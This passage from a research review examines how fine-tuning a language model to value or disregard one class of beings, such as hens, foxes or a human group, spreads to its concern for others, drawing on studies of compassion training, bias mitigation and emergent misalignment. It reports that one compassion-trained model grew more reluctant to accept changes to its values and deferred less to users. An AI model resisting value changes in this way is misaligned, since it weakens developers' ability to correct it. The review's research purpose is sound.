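The model trained on animal welfare also showed more compassion for people than the control did, before and after later training. One question came from someone who wanted to stop a homeless person from asking for money outside their office, and a model scored a point if it showed concern for the homeless person. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say the documents never mentioned humans as objects of compassion, and they take the result as evidence that training strengthened compassion in general.

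The result is encouraging, but the test was small. Only a few questions were about compassion for people, and both models' answers to them often turned into gibberish. The researchers also made many statistical comparisons without correcting for how many they made, which makes a chance result more likely.

The wording of the documents could also explain the spread. They repeatedly used phrases such as "sentient beings" and "welfare considerations", which apply to people as much as to foxes. The model may have learned a general lesson from these phrases, rather than extending a lesson about animals.

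Brazilek and Tidmarsh also report that the trained model's compassion extended to beings absent from the training data. One test question concerns the Klyr, an invented crustacean-like creature that lives on deep-sea vents, and asks whether a research team should take dozens of them to its laboratory. The trained model put more emphasis on leaving them undisturbed. The Klyr is still an animal, though, so this is a much smaller generalization than from animals to people or simulated minds.

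Some of the changes had little to do with compassion. Compared with the control, the trained model was more reluctant to accept deals that would change its values, even when a deal would make it more compassionate but less capable. It also deferred less to users, which a developer who wanted only kinder advice about foxes might not want. Standard tests showed no significant change in power-seeking or in willingness to accept correction.

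### Whether narrowing would spread like widening

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) conclude in a summary of the work that compassion for humans and compassion for other beings support each other in practice. If a model has one general tendency towards compassion, training that weakens it for hens should also weaken it for people, just as strengthening it for foxes seems to have helped the homeless person.

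But there are reasons to expect narrowing to spread less. The compassion documents gave the model no boundary to learn, whereas contrast cases could mark one around hens. Many other parts of a model's training also teach it to protect people. In Kim and colleagues' results, the unaltered models gave low ratings to animals' minds but not to human minds, which is at least consistent with people being harder to exclude.

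How far an exclusion spreads may also depend on the reason the model learns for it. If the training dialogues dismiss hens because they can't talk, the same reason excludes babies. If they dismiss hens because they aren't human, it excludes simulated minds and perhaps the model itself. If the dialogues give no reason, the model has to infer one, and the developer may not discover which until a case comes up that the training didn't cover. General compassion has less of this problem because "it can suffer" is a reason to help in almost every case where it is true.

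Even if a developer excluded only things that can't suffer, such as thermostats, and every training answer was right, the model might become less concerned about beings that can suffer. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes training on answers that were appropriate where they appeared but inappropriate in another setting. On questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. Checking each training answer separately would not have revealed the problem. A model that correctly ignores a thermostat's "distress" in one setting might ignore a patient's distress when a medical monitor reports it.

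Good earlier training may do little to stop a loss of concern for one class from spreading to others. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models, including one whose early training contained extra text about well-behaved AI systems. That model behaved better at first, but all four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Those examples were openly harmful, so they are a harsher test than calm dialogues about hens. Still, a developer can't assume that a model that starts out compassionate will stay compassionate towards everyone outside the excluded class.

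#### Concern that fades by itself

Fine-tuning can also weaken concern without teaching the model to exclude any class. The score of the model trained on compassion documents fell from 76.8% to 47.9% after fine-tuning on 2,500 examples unrelated to animals. In another of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers greatly reduced compassion scores, but reinforcement learning that rewarded generally helpful answers did not.

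This makes an exclusion experiment harder to interpret. If a model seems less concerned about pigs after learning to disregard hens, the exclusion may have spread, or training on a few thousand dialogues about one narrow subject may have weakened concern the model already had. The style of the texts could also contribute. A model trained on thousands of texts that treat an overheated shed purely as a ventilation problem may learn to discuss hens without considering their welfare, even if none of the texts deny that hens matter.

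To separate these explanations, the researcher needs to train a second copy of the model on dialogues about hens that are equally narrow but take no moral position. If both copies become less concerned about pigs, the exclusion probably isn't the cause.

### Training about one human group

Research on social bias tests more directly how training about one group affects others, although its aim is fairer treatment rather than exclusion. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about gender, then tested them on questions about age, race, religion, disability and other characteristics. In one gender question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say who is a good teacher. Unless the text gives more information, the right answer is that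 nobody can tell.

Overall accuracy improved for every characteristic in all three models, by averages of 3.69% to 14.52%, so training on gender seemed to help other groups. But on questions where the text didn't contain the answer, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also fell for sexual orientation and disability. Some of the overall improvement may have come from practice with the test's format, since the training and test questions came from the same collection.

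In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods of reducing bias to ten models, each time targeting race, religion, gender or profession. The models did significantly worse in 31.5% of the tests on characteristics that hadn't been targeted. The score combined fairness with the ability to tell a sensible sentence from an irrelevant one, so general damage to the models may explain part of the decline. None of the methods closely resembles fine-tuning on dialogues, since three changed the prompt or the model's internal activity instead of its parameters, and the fourth edited only a small part of the parameters.

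*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that, in much smaller and older models, reducing gender and race bias also improved scores for nationality, religion and physical appearance. Together, these results suggest that training about one group often affects others, but in a direction that is hard to predict. They also show that averages can hide such effects, so a developer who excluded hens and then measured concern for "animals" or "people" as a whole could miss a sharp drop for pigs or for disabled people.

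### Prejudices that go together in people

People who are hostile to one outside group are often hostile to others, a pattern psychologists call generalised prejudice. It seems to extend to animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues cite *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice* (2016), which links prejudice against animals and against ethnic groups to social dominance, a preference for some groups to rank above others.

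A correlation between prejudice against animals and prejudice against people doesn't mean that training a model to look down on hens will make it look down on people. A preference for hierarchy might produce both prejudices. If so, we shouldn't expect a civil servant whose employer makes her leave hens out of her cost estimates to treat ethnic minorities any worse, because following that rule doesn't give her the preference.

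Fine-tuning may work differently. If a stranger says that hens don't matter, that is some reason to suspect that he likes hierarchy, and so to expect that he is prejudiced against people too. On the persona account, a model fine-tuned to say the same could likewise pick up the prejudice against people, because it has read a lot of text by people in whom the two prejudices go together.

The human evidence is therefore only suggestive, and its relevance depends on whether the persona account is right. If it is, a model that had learned to prefer hierarchy should first become colder towards people whom others already look down on, such as homeless people. A test that measured only concern for people in general might not detect this.
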